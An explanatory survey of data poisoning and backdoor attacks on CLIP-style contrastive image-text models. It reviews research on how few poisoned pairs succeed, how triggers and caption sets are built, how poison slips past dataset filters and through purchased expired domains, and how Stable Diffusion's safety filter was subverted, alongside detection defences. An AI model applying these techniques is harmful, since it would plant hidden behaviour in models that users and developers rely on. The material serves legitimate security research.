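# Why contrastive image-text training is easy to poison

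## Contrastive image-text training and data poisoning

Contrastive image-text training teaches a computer model to relate images to language. Developers collect a very large number of images from the web, along with the text that appeared beside each one. They then train two neural networks, one for images and one for text, until they give similar outputs for an image and its own caption. OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) made the method widely known, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

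In a data poisoning attack, someone adds false examples to a model's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose but otherwise works normally. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study this attack on contrastive image-text models. They found that a handful of false pairs among millions could be enough.

Contrastive image-text training is still heavily used. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls contrastive training on noisy image-text pairs from the web the dominant paradigm for learning visual representations that transfer to new tasks. CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 also serve as image encoders in multimodal language models, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks them in that role. SigLIP 2 uses a somewhat different loss function from CLIP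 but also learns from web images and their text.

### Two encoders and one space

The image encoder turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into another list. In CLIP, the image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network, long the standard design for vision) or a Vision Transformer, and the text encoder is a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The two lists can differ in size, so each encoder ends in a linear projection, a learned matrix that maps its list to a vector of a common size. A last step rescales each vector to length 1. The result is the embedding of the image or caption. Image and caption embeddings have the same size, so they lie in one shared space.

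Closeness in that space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A user can therefore compare a photograph directly with a sentence, and so can an attacker, who aims to bring one photograph's embedding close to the wrong sentences.

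### The loss, and a batch of three

Radford and colleagues started both encoders from random weights. Training proceeds in steps, and each step draws a batch of N pairs. N images and N captions allow N² pairings, of which N really occurred and N² − N did not. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion pairings per step; Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024. The loss function turns all the similarities in a batch into one number, which training then lowers. In lightly simplified notation, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, write it as

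$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_k, v_j\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $u_j$ is the embedding of the j-th image in the batch and $v_j$ is the embedding of its caption. The inner product $\langle u_j, v_k\rangle$ is the cosine similarity of image j and caption k. The index k runs over the whole batch, and the temperature $\tau$ (tau) is a positive number that divides every similarity. The first fraction is a softmax over all N captions. It gives the share of image j's total score that goes to its own caption. The second fraction is a softmax over all N images and gives the share of caption j's total score that goes to its own image. The loss is zero only if every share is 1.

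This is the symmetric InfoNCE loss. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the name and posed the task as picking one true sample from a set with N − 1 false ones. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applied the loss in both directions to medical images and their descriptions. Radford and colleagues later simplified the method and scaled it up.

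Take a batch of three. A photograph of a dog comes with "Max enjoying the first snow", a photograph of a bicycle with "vintage road bike, one owner", and a photograph of noodles with "Tuesday lunch special". The nine similarities form a grid with images as rows and captions as columns, and the real pairs sit on the diagonal. Suppose the dog photograph has similarity 0.30 to its own caption, 0.10 to the bicycle's and 0.05 to the noodles'. With a temperature of 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the softmax gives the dog's own caption about 92 percent of the total, and the loss for that row is the negative logarithm of 0.92, or about 0.08. With a temperature of 1 the same similarities would give the right caption only 38 percent and a loss of about 0.95. The other two rows and the three columns go through the same arithmetic, and the average of the six results is the loss for the batch. Training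 then nudges the weights of both encoders so that the three similarities on the diagonal rise relative to the six off it. (The temperature is itself one of the learned numbers. Radford and colleagues stopped it from falling below 0.01, because training became unstable otherwise.)

If an attacker replaces the dog's caption with "a ripe banana on a plate", the training procedure stays the same. The "labels" in Radford and colleagues' pseudocode are just row numbers, so the correct caption for the image in row 2 is whatever text is in row 2. The loss uses no other evidence about what the image shows, so training pulls the dog towards the banana caption by the same rule it applies to correctly captioned pairs.

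### Two ways to classify with a trained model

In zero-shot classification, the user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label, and the model picks the label whose prompt embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. The user needs no labelled images. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes.

A linear probe uses the image encoder without the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, runs labelled images through it and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis trained their probe on 50,000 ImageNet images.

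### Where the pairs come from

Radford and colleagues turned to web text because the alternatives were small or narrow. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which relied on paid workers to describe the images, had roughly 100,000 training photographs each. ImageNet was larger, but each of its images has one label from a fixed list, and Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate that the labelling cost several million dollars. Captions already on web pages cost almost nothing and can describe anything. OpenAI gathered 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query to prevent common subjects from dominating.

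OpenAI never released that collection, so outside researchers mostly train on open ones, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Two of these recur in the poisoning experiments. The smaller is Conceptual Captions, which Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) extracted from billions of web pages. An automatic pipeline filtered and tidied its captions, which come from alt-text, the description a site's author can attach to an image in the page's code. The page for Google's dataset lists 3,318,333 training pairs, with captions averaging about ten words.

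The larger dataset is a subset of YFCC100M. Thomee, Shamma and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, assembled this collection of some 99 million photographs and a few videos, which users uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Many of the titles are camera file names, so Radford and colleagues kept only the 15 million photographs with a title or description in natural English.

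Both are small by present standards. LAION-5B, an open collection described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), has 5.85 billion pairs, too many to check by hand. Developers run automatic filters, which typically drop very short captions, damaged images, captions in the wrong language and duplicates. Carlini and Terzis point out that these filters are meant to remove obvious noise, not to provide security. An attacker can get many copies of an image past a filter for exact duplicates by adding faint random noise to each copy or changing a few words in the captions, and the attack works just as well. LAION-5B also kept only pairs whose image and text roughly matched according to CLIP itself. An attacker can get around this check too, though it looks like a more serious obstacle than the other filters. LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh,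 so whoever controls an address can swap the image after the check.

### What the attacker does

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Experiments on CLIP-like models cover two forms of it.

In **targeted poisoning**, the attacker picks a single image and a wrong label for it, such as a particular photograph of a dog and the label "basketball". The attacker adds copies of that photograph to the training data, each with a different caption about basketball, such as "a photo of a kid playing with a basketball". Carlini and Terzis call these captions the caption set. The poison is the set of all pairs (x′, c), where x′ is the chosen image and c is a caption from the caption set. If the attack works, the model labels that photograph "basketball" and still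 recognises other dogs.

A **backdoor** is meant to make the model give a label chosen by the attacker to any image that bears a **trigger**, a mark that can go on any image. To create one, the attacker adds many different images to the training data, all bearing the trigger and all with captions naming the label. The trigger in Carlini and Terzis's experiments was a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about half a percent of the area. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, also tried triggers that are hard for a person to see. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor also requires someone to put the trigger on the image at the time of use.

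Nearly all of these attacks are dirty-label, meaning the caption is false. Bansal and colleagues included one clean-label attack for comparison, in which they put the trigger only on images whose captions already mentioned a banana and left the captions unchanged.

The standard attacker in this literature can add a small number of pairs, choosing both image and caption, but cannot change the training code, the model's weights or the other pairs, or control how people later use the model. Yang and colleagues also let the attacker know the model's architecture and training settings, and cap the poison at 0.05 percent of the data for targeted poisoning and 0.15 percent for backdoors. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also considers a far stronger attacker, who runs the training and then publishes the poisoned model.

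The most realistic attacker is perhaps a weaker one. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that many web domains listed in these datasets had expired and were for sale. A buyer can serve any image from such a domain but cannot change the caption already in the dataset. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, which is about the size of CLIP's training set. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

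**Attack success rate** measures how often a poisoning attack works, and it is calculated differently for the two attacks. For a backdoor, it is the share of test images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label, excluding images that already belong to that class. It can be computed from a single poisoned model. Targeted poisoning aims to mislabel only one image, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted the fraction that gave the chosen image the chosen label. A 40 percent rate for targeted poisoning therefore means that the attack fails in most models, while the same rate for a backdoor means that one model gives the attacker's label to two in five of the test images with the trigger. Neither rate measures overall damage to the model. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one, so an ordinary accuracy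 test would not reveal the attack.

### Four places to look for the weakness

It is not obvious why contrastive image-text training is easy to poison. An attacker can put wrong labels directly into an ordinary classifier's training data. With CLIP, the attacker can only try to move an embedding, which may not change the classification. The weakness could lie in the loss, the open-ended captions, how people use the model, or who can write the training data.

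Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, attribute this vulnerability to the loss. They argue that because the model learns similarities between examples, with no explicit boundaries between classes, a few altered inputs can distort the embedding space out of proportion to their number. Their paper is a review, and they base this explanation on reasoning, not measurement.

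Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six attacks on contrastive models that train on images alone and found the attacks unreliable. They consider such models harder to backdoor than supervised ones because the attacker has no label to falsify. They also think a false caption can serve the same purpose as a false label. If they are right, image-text training is easy to poison more because of its captions than because of its contrastive objective.

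Whether a backdoor works also depends on how the model is used. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) rebuilt Carlini and Terzis's backdoor and found that it succeeded almost every time when a classifier used the image embeddings, but almost never when the same model matched images with text queries. Carlini and Terzis emphasize the risk of training on data from the open internet without human review, which would apply to a model with any loss function.

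These explanations can all be partly true, and CLIP has all the suspected causes at once. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one cause and keep the others the same, for example by replacing the loss but keeping the captions.

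## How few poisoned pairs are enough

Three false pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions were enough for Carlini and Terzis to make about 40 percent of the models they trained give a particular photograph the label they had selected for it. Luck cannot explain this result, because they drew each photograph at random from the dataset's validation images and each label at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a model that guessed would have picked the selected label only about once in a thousand times.

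"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" trained CLIP with its default ResNet-50 image encoder, in batches of 1,024 pairs, for 30 epochs (full passes through the data), and varied the number of poisoned pairs from 1 to 512. Each attack concerns only its own photograph, so the same 32 models could be used to test several attacks. With one poisoned pair per million, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time on Conceptual Captions (3 poisoned pairs in 3 million) and 20 percent of the time on the YFCC subset (15 in 15 million). If each result comes from 32 models, those rates amount to about 13 and 6 successes, so I would not read much into the exact percentages.

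A backdoor takes more poisoned pairs, presumably because the model has to learn to respond to the patch on any image. With 300 patched images in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01 percent of the data, the attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time. Each model could carry only one backdoor, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for every poison count, using nearly 10,000 GPU-hours in total.

### The same attack with other training settings

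Bansal and colleagues made backdoored models to test their defence, CleanCLIP, and these were much easier to produce than in the earlier experiment. They put a patch of the same size on images from the same dataset. The success rate was 95.3 percent with 75 poisoned pairs, 98.1 percent with 300 and 99.9 percent with 1,500. So a quarter of the poison used in the earlier experiment gave almost twice the success rate. Each figure comes from a single model, so the spread between training runs is unknown, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

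Bansal and colleagues trained on each poisoned pair 64 times, once per epoch, compared with 30 times for Carlini and Terzis. They also used smaller batches, of 128 pairs, which meant more weight updates per epoch. In total, their models went through about 1.5 million updates, against roughly 88,000 in the earlier work.

A later experiment suggests that explanation is incomplete. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) went back to batches of 1,024 and 30 epochs, but had only 2.3 million pairs because many links in Conceptual Captions had expired. They poisoned 0.01 percent of the pairs, about 230, and the backdoor worked on 100 percent of test images.

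| Experiment | Poisoned pairs | Success rate | Batch size | Epochs | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 of 3 million | about 50% | 1,024 | 30 | SGD with momentum |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 of 3 million | 98.1% | 128 | 64 | AdamW |
| Huang and colleagues | about 230 of 2.3 million | 100% | 1,024 | 30 | AdamW |

One remaining possible cause of the gap is the optimizer, the rule that uses the loss to update the weights. AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight, while SGD with momentum does not. The learning rates also differed. Carlini and Terzis used 0.0002, Bansal and colleagues used 0.0005, and Huang and colleagues used 0.001. The poisoned captions may also have mattered, since the two later groups wrote theirs from templates such as "a photo of a banana", while Carlini and Terzis took captions from the dataset. These settings changed together,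 so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, two independent groups came close to 100 percent at the same poison rate or a lower one, so the original 50 percent now looks like a low estimate.

### Count and rate

These results can be stated as a poison count (300 pairs) or a poison rate (0.01 percent). The two are equivalent for a dataset of fixed size, but the distinction matters when judging whether a larger dataset is safer. If the attack's success depends on the rate, an attacker needs 100 times as many pairs to poison a dataset 100 times as large, whereas if it depends on the count, the same 300 pairs are enough.

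Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping the count fixed and changing the size of the dataset. Training 32 models for every size would have taken too much compute, so they trained eight and used a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score. This is how much more similar the embeddings of two different patched images are than those of two ordinary images, measured in standard deviations. In one poisoned model, the typical cosine similarity was 0.1 for two ordinary images and 0.78 for two patched images, a difference of about five standard deviations.

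With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed about the same as the training set grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6 percent to 0.01 percent. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed steady until the training set reached 1 million pairs, then fell at 2 and 3 million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that above some threshold number of poisoned pairs, adding clean data does little to dilute the poison.

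Over 30 epochs, 300 poisoned pairs give a model 9,000 exposures to the poison, however large the dataset is. A larger dataset only adds clean pairs, and few of those contain the patch or anything like it, so they do little to make the model unlearn what the patch predicts.

However, the z-score shows only that patched images end up close together, not that they end up close to the attacker's label. At 3 million pairs, 300 poisons produced a high z-score but only about 50 percent success. Bansal and colleagues measured success directly in a similar test. They put 1,500 poisoned pairs into datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs, and the success rates were 99.7, 98.9 and 99.9 percent. This is consistent with count mattering more than rate, but 1,500 is so many that the test could hardly have found a threshold. For Carlini and Terzis, 75 poisoned pairs became less effective above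 1 million pairs, but Bansal and colleagues got 95 percent success with 75 at 3 million, so if there is a threshold, it depends on how the model is trained.

For targeted poisoning, there is weaker evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. If only the number mattered, 15 poisoned pairs in YFCC should have done better than three in Conceptual Captions, but they did worse. The two datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison alone proves little. However, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which used only 1 million pairs in its experiments, notes that attacks succeed more often on a dataset of that size than on one of 3 million.

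That paper also illustrates why success rates for targeted poisoning are hard to compare. Training 32 models takes about 3,200 GPU-hours, so the researchers trained one model, targeted many images in it and reported the share that received the wrong label. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with 24 images in 1 million pairs, but gave each image 35 false captions and trained for only 10 epochs. An earlier attack method succeeded on 15 of the 24 images and the paper's own method on 23. Success stopped rising at about 35 captions per image, but fewer can sometimes be enough. Carlini and Terzis had some success with three, in a larger dataset but with three times as many epochs.

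### Model size, encoder and trigger

Larger models were easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to train models above their usual size of about 30 million parameters (adjustable weights), so they tried smaller ones. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million, results varied between runs, with a z-score of 5.4 in one and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, the z-score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The trend is worrying because developers generally want larger models, but it covers a narrow range of sizes.

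Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that a newer encoder design is not necessarily easier to attack. They repeated their experiments with ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, and report a 99.8 percent success rate for the patch, but at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, ten times what the ResNet-50 needed. They had searched coarsely for the lowest rates that worked, which suggests that 0.01 percent was not enough for the Vision Transformer. The difference was larger for WaNet, a trigger that warps the image slightly. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, it succeeded on 83.8 percent of images with the ResNet-50 and 12.2 percent with the Vision Transformer. The small dataset may be part of the reason, since Vision Transformers tend to need a lot of data. Targeted poisoning, however, worked on both encoders at 0.01 percent.

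The number of poisoned pairs needed also depends on the trigger's size and position, so a figure such as 300 applies only to a particular trigger. Carlini and Terzis found that with 75 poisoned pairs, a 2-by-2-pixel patch had no effect, while a 4-by-4 patch began to work. With so few pairs, a patch that was always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, and a patch in random positions gave almost zero. Above 300 pairs, random placement became the stronger attack.

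A backdoor can sometimes arise without anyone planting poisoned pairs. In Conceptual Captions, Huang and colleagues found 798 pairs with similar pictures of a birthday cake and the same caption about a cake and its number-shaped candles. They suspected that this repetition had accidentally created a backdoor. To check, they started from one of the cake pictures and used optimization to find a pattern that would pull other images towards that caption. The pattern succeeded on 92.4 percent of the ImageNet test images they added it to. A pattern found the same way for a public model trained on the larger Conceptual 12M dataset succeeded on 98.9 percent.

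An optimizer can also find patterns that fool a clean model, so a control experiment ran the procedure twice for an ordinary caption about a great white shark and got 45.4 and 13.1 percent. The control was not quite fair, because it started from random noise instead of a relevant picture. I still find the accidental backdoor plausible, because 798 is well above the counts that worked in deliberate attacks.

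### Hundreds of millions of pairs

Most of these experiments used no more than a few million pairs, while CLIP trained on 400 million. Huang and colleagues used somewhat larger datasets. At a poison rate of 0.01 percent, the patch succeeded on 100 percent of images with Conceptual 12M and 96.9 percent with RedCaps, a dataset of images and captions from Reddit.

Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning at CLIP's scale, on LAION-400M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the word whose images were on web domains that anyone could buy. The domains for all ten classes would have cost at most $1,000. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced each class's 1,000 images with a single unrelated photograph. They then trained one model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder for 32 epochs, using a batch size of 3,072. The model gave six of the ten photographs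 the attacker's label.

The researchers planted ten more attacks in the same model, aimed at the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. This filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of a list of unsafe concepts. For each attack, the researchers paired a harmless image with 1,000 captions that the dataset's metadata marked as unsafe. The filter then flagged nine of the ten images.

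The 1,000 poisoned pairs for each target are 0.00025 percent of the dataset. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the attacker also did not control the captions, and some of the 1,000 captions with the word "apple" may have had little to do with the fruit. Six attacks still worked, which is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a dataset.

The experiment does not show how few pairs would have been enough. The researchers tested only one poison count, a rather high 2.5 poisoned pairs per million, compared with one per million in the first targeted attacks. They also did not test a backdoor. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a backdoor in LAION-400M would take 40,000 poisoned pairs. Experiments with fixed counts suggest that far fewer might be enough, but they used datasets of at most 3 million pairs, so applying their results to 400 million means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100.

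### Attackers who control the training

Some papers report high success rates on models that had already learned from 400 million pairs, but they add the poisoned pairs in later training, so they don't show how few would be enough in the original training. Bansal and colleagues trained OpenAI's released CLIP model further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 carried the patch, and the backdoor succeeded on 94.6 percent of test images. *BadCLIP++* reports 99.99 percent with the same numbers of total and poisoned pairs, but its attacker also adds terms to the loss function that hold the embeddings of triggered images close together and make the backdoor harder to remove.

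Both attacks added the poison in the final stage of training, after the original training on 400 million clean pairs. It made up 0.3 percent of the data in that stage, 30 times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor experiment. These attacks are a danger to people who download models from strangers. But someone who can only put images and captions on the web can't control the final stage, so the results don't show how few pairs that person would need.

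## What a poisoned caption has to say

An attacker who can only put image-caption pairs on the web has no label to falsify, so the caption has to link the image to the attacker's chosen concept. In most of the experiments so far, captions did this just by naming the concept. For example, captioning a photograph of a dog "a photo of a banana" or "ripe bananas at the market" pulls the photograph's embedding in much the same direction.

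### Many phrasings, one region

Contrastive training scores a caption's embedding only by which images it matches. Radford and colleagues first tried a model that predicted the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, which they attributed to the variety of things people write next to pictures. They switched to the easier task of predicting which text, taken as a whole, belongs to which image. In that task, wording matters only as far as it helps tell images apart. Photographs of bananas look alike, so their embeddings lie close together, and the captions matched to them end up close together too.

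In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies showing that CLIP captures which objects a text mentions better than how those objects relate. In their own data, poisoned captions were much more similar to one another than ordinary captions were, and the backdoor detector they built relies partly on this similarity.

Some of that similarity comes from the shared template, but probably not all of it. When Chen and colleagues used templates, their detector rated a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one 95.8 percent of the time. The figure was 94.8 percent with paraphrases and 93.9 percent with independently written descriptions of the target. The detector also compares each caption with its image, so this is only indirect evidence about the captions.

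A simplified calculation shows why closeness is enough. Write the embedding of the i-th poisoned caption as

$$v_i = a\,c + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;e_i$$

Here $c$ is a vector of length 1 for the concept that all the captions name, $e_i$ is a vector of length 1 for the details peculiar to caption i, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the caption is about the concept. Suppose the details are unrelated, so that every $e_i$ is at right angles to $c$ and to the others. If each of n poisoned pairs pulls the image towards its own caption with equal force, the combined pull follows the sum of the $v_i$. The cosine similarity between that sum and $c$ is

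$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a^2)/n}}$$

With $a$ = 0.7, this is 0.70 for one caption, 0.86 for three and 0.95 for ten. With more captions, the shared concept adds up, while the details point in different directions and matter less. Real captions are messier, and the calculation leaves out the other captions in the batch, so the numbers are only illustrative.

### Two ways to build a caption set

Carlini and Terzis built their caption sets in two ways. The first, which they call naive, was to search the training dataset for every caption containing the target word. For "basketball", the search finds captions such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", but also "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which describes a different object.

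The second way was to use the 80 prompt templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball" and "a toy basketball". This assumes that the attacker knows what the user will later type. Carlini and Terzis avoided that assumption in their backdoor experiments by using only captions from the dataset.

Carlini and Terzis say the first method still works because most of the captions it finds are right. The calculation above supports this. If three in ten captions are unrelated to the concept and to one another, the similarity falls only from 0.95 to 0.89. If those three all refer to the same wrong thing, it falls to 0.81. A label such as "crane", which names both a bird and a machine, should therefore be a worse target than "basketball". But they did not vary the share of misleading captions, so their experiments do not show how many it would take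 for the attack to fail.

Researchers still use both methods. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) lists them as the attacker's two options, and *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses captions containing the word "banana" as the target. Banana is a common target in this literature. Huang and colleagues explain that they chose the word because it is an ImageNet class and appears often in Conceptual Captions. The word is also concrete, and bananas look much the same in every photograph, so success rates for bananas may overstate how well attacks work on vaguer or rarer targets.

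The search method has particular trouble with rare targets. Yao and colleagues searched a million web captions and found fewer than 30 suitable ones for more than half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The captions that do exist often contain many words about something else. This seems to matter, because the rise from 15 to 23 successes out of 24 described earlier came from using captions whose incidental content also suited the target. On YFCC, the same change raised the count from 16 to 22.

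### Any concept can be the target

An attacker who falsifies an ordinary classifier's labels has to choose from its fixed list of classes. Radford and colleagues mention two earlier systems that learned from huge image collections but were limited to 1,000 and 18,291 classes. CLIP has an **open vocabulary**, meaning it can work with any concept people can put into words.

The closest thing CLIP had to a list of classes was the set of 500,000 search queries that OpenAI used to gather its training pairs. OpenAI started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. It then added word pairs that often occur together, the names of popular Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. An attacker can in principle target a dog breed, a brand or a style of painting, as long as the model has learned a region for it. The attacks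 on Stable Diffusion's safety filter showed that the target doesn't have to be an object.

The attacker can't be sure what the model will answer, because the user writes the list of classes after training. A dog image embedded among the basketball captions will get the label "basketball" only if the user's list includes it. Carlini and Terzis think this uncertainty makes contrastive models harder to poison than supervised ones.

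An open vocabulary also removes an easy check. A script can reject a label that is not on the list, but any string of words could be a caption, and many web captions are wrong by accident. Huang and colleagues found entries in Conceptual Captions where a notice that the image was no longer available had replaced the picture, but the old caption remained. When they deleted the 10 percent of a poisoned dataset that their detector considered most unusual, the backdoor disappeared and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 17.0 to 16.2 percent, which suggests that the model had learned little from many of the deleted pairs.

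One remedy is to have a trained CLIP model score how well each image matches its caption, then discard pairs that score poorly. When Chen and colleagues tested this scoring on a patch backdoor, a random poisoned pair scored lower than a random clean one 99.6 percent of the time. But many clean pairs also scored poorly, so a filter strict enough to catch every poisoned pair would also have discarded 34 percent of the clean ones, or about a million pairs in a dataset of 3 million.

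False captions are easier to spot as a group, because hundreds that name the same concept resemble each other, while a single one looks like ordinary noise. Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses this resemblance as well as the match between image and caption. It could catch every poisoned pair in the same attack while discarding only 3.5 percent of the clean ones.

### Template captions and natural captions

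Template captions and natural descriptions of the target both work, but templates seem to produce a stronger backdoor. In the most direct comparison, Chen and colleagues made the trigger the same way each time and changed the captions. Without any defence, the backdoor succeeded on 90.3 percent of images when the poisoned captions were templates, 82.4 percent when they were paraphrases of the templates, and 78.7 percent when they were natural descriptions.

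They attribute the drop to a weaker and less consistent signal, which makes the backdoor harder to learn. For example, a natural description of a cat may mention fur, which dogs also have. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a smaller $a$, because less of each caption is specific to the target.

The drop is modest, and the comparison has limits. Chen and colleagues give one figure for each kind of caption and don't show how much it would vary between training runs. Their models were about 58 percent accurate on ImageNet, far better than a model trained only on Conceptual Captions, so the models almost certainly started from a pretrained CLIP. The researchers had also designed the trigger to move images towards the target's text embeddings before any poisoned training, so the attack depended less on the captions. The choice of caption might matter more with an arbitrary patch.

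Huang and colleagues ran a clean-label test, adding the patch only to images already captioned as bananas. The result supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. With about 1,600 poisoned pairs (0.07 percent of the data), the backdoor succeeded on 95.0 percent of test images with a ResNet-50 and 19.0 percent with a Vision Transformer. With template captions on unrelated images, about 230 pairs were enough for 100 percent on the ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues suggest that the repeated keyword in template captions gives a strong signal, much like a supervised label, while unchanged captions are more diverse. But the images differ too. Most of the clean-label images presumably show bananas, so the model can match them to their captions without learning anything about the patch.

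Natural captions can be good enough when the target is a single photograph. The targeted attack by Huang and colleagues that worked with both encoders used existing captions containing "banana". This result covers only one photograph, but the original experiments chose their targets at random, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

If the captions vary in wording but all clearly name the same concept, these results can be reconciled with Carlini and Terzis's advice to use a diverse caption set. They wanted diversity because it makes the image encoder more likely than the text encoder to learn the false pairs.

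### A caption that nobody planted

The accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions shows what a caption may be able to do without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found it while testing their detector on the original, unpoisoned dataset. They ranked the images by how isolated their embeddings were and checked the top of the list by hand. Besides the notices about missing images, they found the similar pictures of a birthday cake mentioned earlier, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

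The 798 copies are about 0.03 percent of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate at which a deliberate patch had always succeeded. The caption is clumsy, but it apparently describes the pictures correctly. It also doesn't match any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a supervised model trained on those classes could not have had this backdoor.

Huang and colleagues recovered patterns that pulled more than 90 percent of test images towards the cake caption, both in their own model and in a public one. The public model was a ResNet-50 released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. It was trained on the larger Conceptual 12M dataset. The count of 798 applies only to the smaller dataset, so the cause of the effect in the public model is less clear.

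The high success rates may also overstate the problem. The search for the pattern started with a cake picture covering the whole test image and was meant to shrink the covered area without losing the match with the caption. If much of the cake was still visible at the end, an unpoisoned model might also have matched the image to the cake caption. A fairer control than the great white shark one would start from a picture of another object and target an ordinary caption describing it.

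## How the encoders absorb a false pair

Suppose an attacker captions a photograph of a dog "basketball point guard attempts a dunk". Training raises the similarity of the two embeddings, and Carlini and Terzis point out that this can happen in three ways. The image encoder can move the photograph towards the caption, the text encoder can move the caption towards the photograph, or both can move part of the way. (Their text says that the model minimises the inner product of the two embeddings, but training maximises it.)

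An attacker who wants the dog photograph misclassified needs its embedding to move. The loss on the false pair falls just as far if the text encoder instead moves the embedding of that one caption next to the photograph's. But then the embedding of the prompt "a photo of a basketball" stays where it was, and the model still labels the photograph "dog".

The loss pulls the image embedding $u$ and the caption embedding $v$ toward each other with equal strength. The part of the loss that rewards a match is $-\langle u, v\rangle/\tau$. Its gradient is $-v/\tau$ with respect to $u$ and $-u/\tau$ with respect to $v$, so a training step adds a little of $v$ to $u$ and a little of $u$ to $v$. These additions are the same size because both vectors have length 1.

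### Many captions on one image

To make the image encoder change instead of the text encoder, Carlini and Terzis pair the same photograph of a dog with many different captions. The text encoder would have to move every caption to the dog, while the image encoder only has to move one photograph. They argue that moving the photograph is simpler, so the model is more likely to learn to do that.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of different captions could matter. Suppose training can move the embeddings freely, and each time a pair comes up, its image and caption take equal steps towards each other. If one image has n different captions that all start in the same place, each pass through the data moves the image n steps and each caption one. When they meet, the image has covered $n/(n+1)$ of the distance, which is half for one caption, 75 percent for three and 91 percent for ten.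 If a single caption were repeated ten times instead, the image would still cover only half the distance, because the caption would also take ten steps.

Real embeddings can't move freely, because all captions go through the same text encoder. If every false caption contains the word "basketball", the text encoder could in principle fit them all by changing how it represents that word. The correctly captioned data probably prevents this. Real photographs of basketballs also have captions with that word, and moving its representation towards one dog photograph would raise the loss on all of those pairs. No correct caption constrains the dog photograph in the same way, because the target photographs were validation images, which the model does not otherwise train on. Other photographs of dogs limit how much the image encoder can change its representation of dogs in general, but it can still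 respond to details found only in the target photograph.

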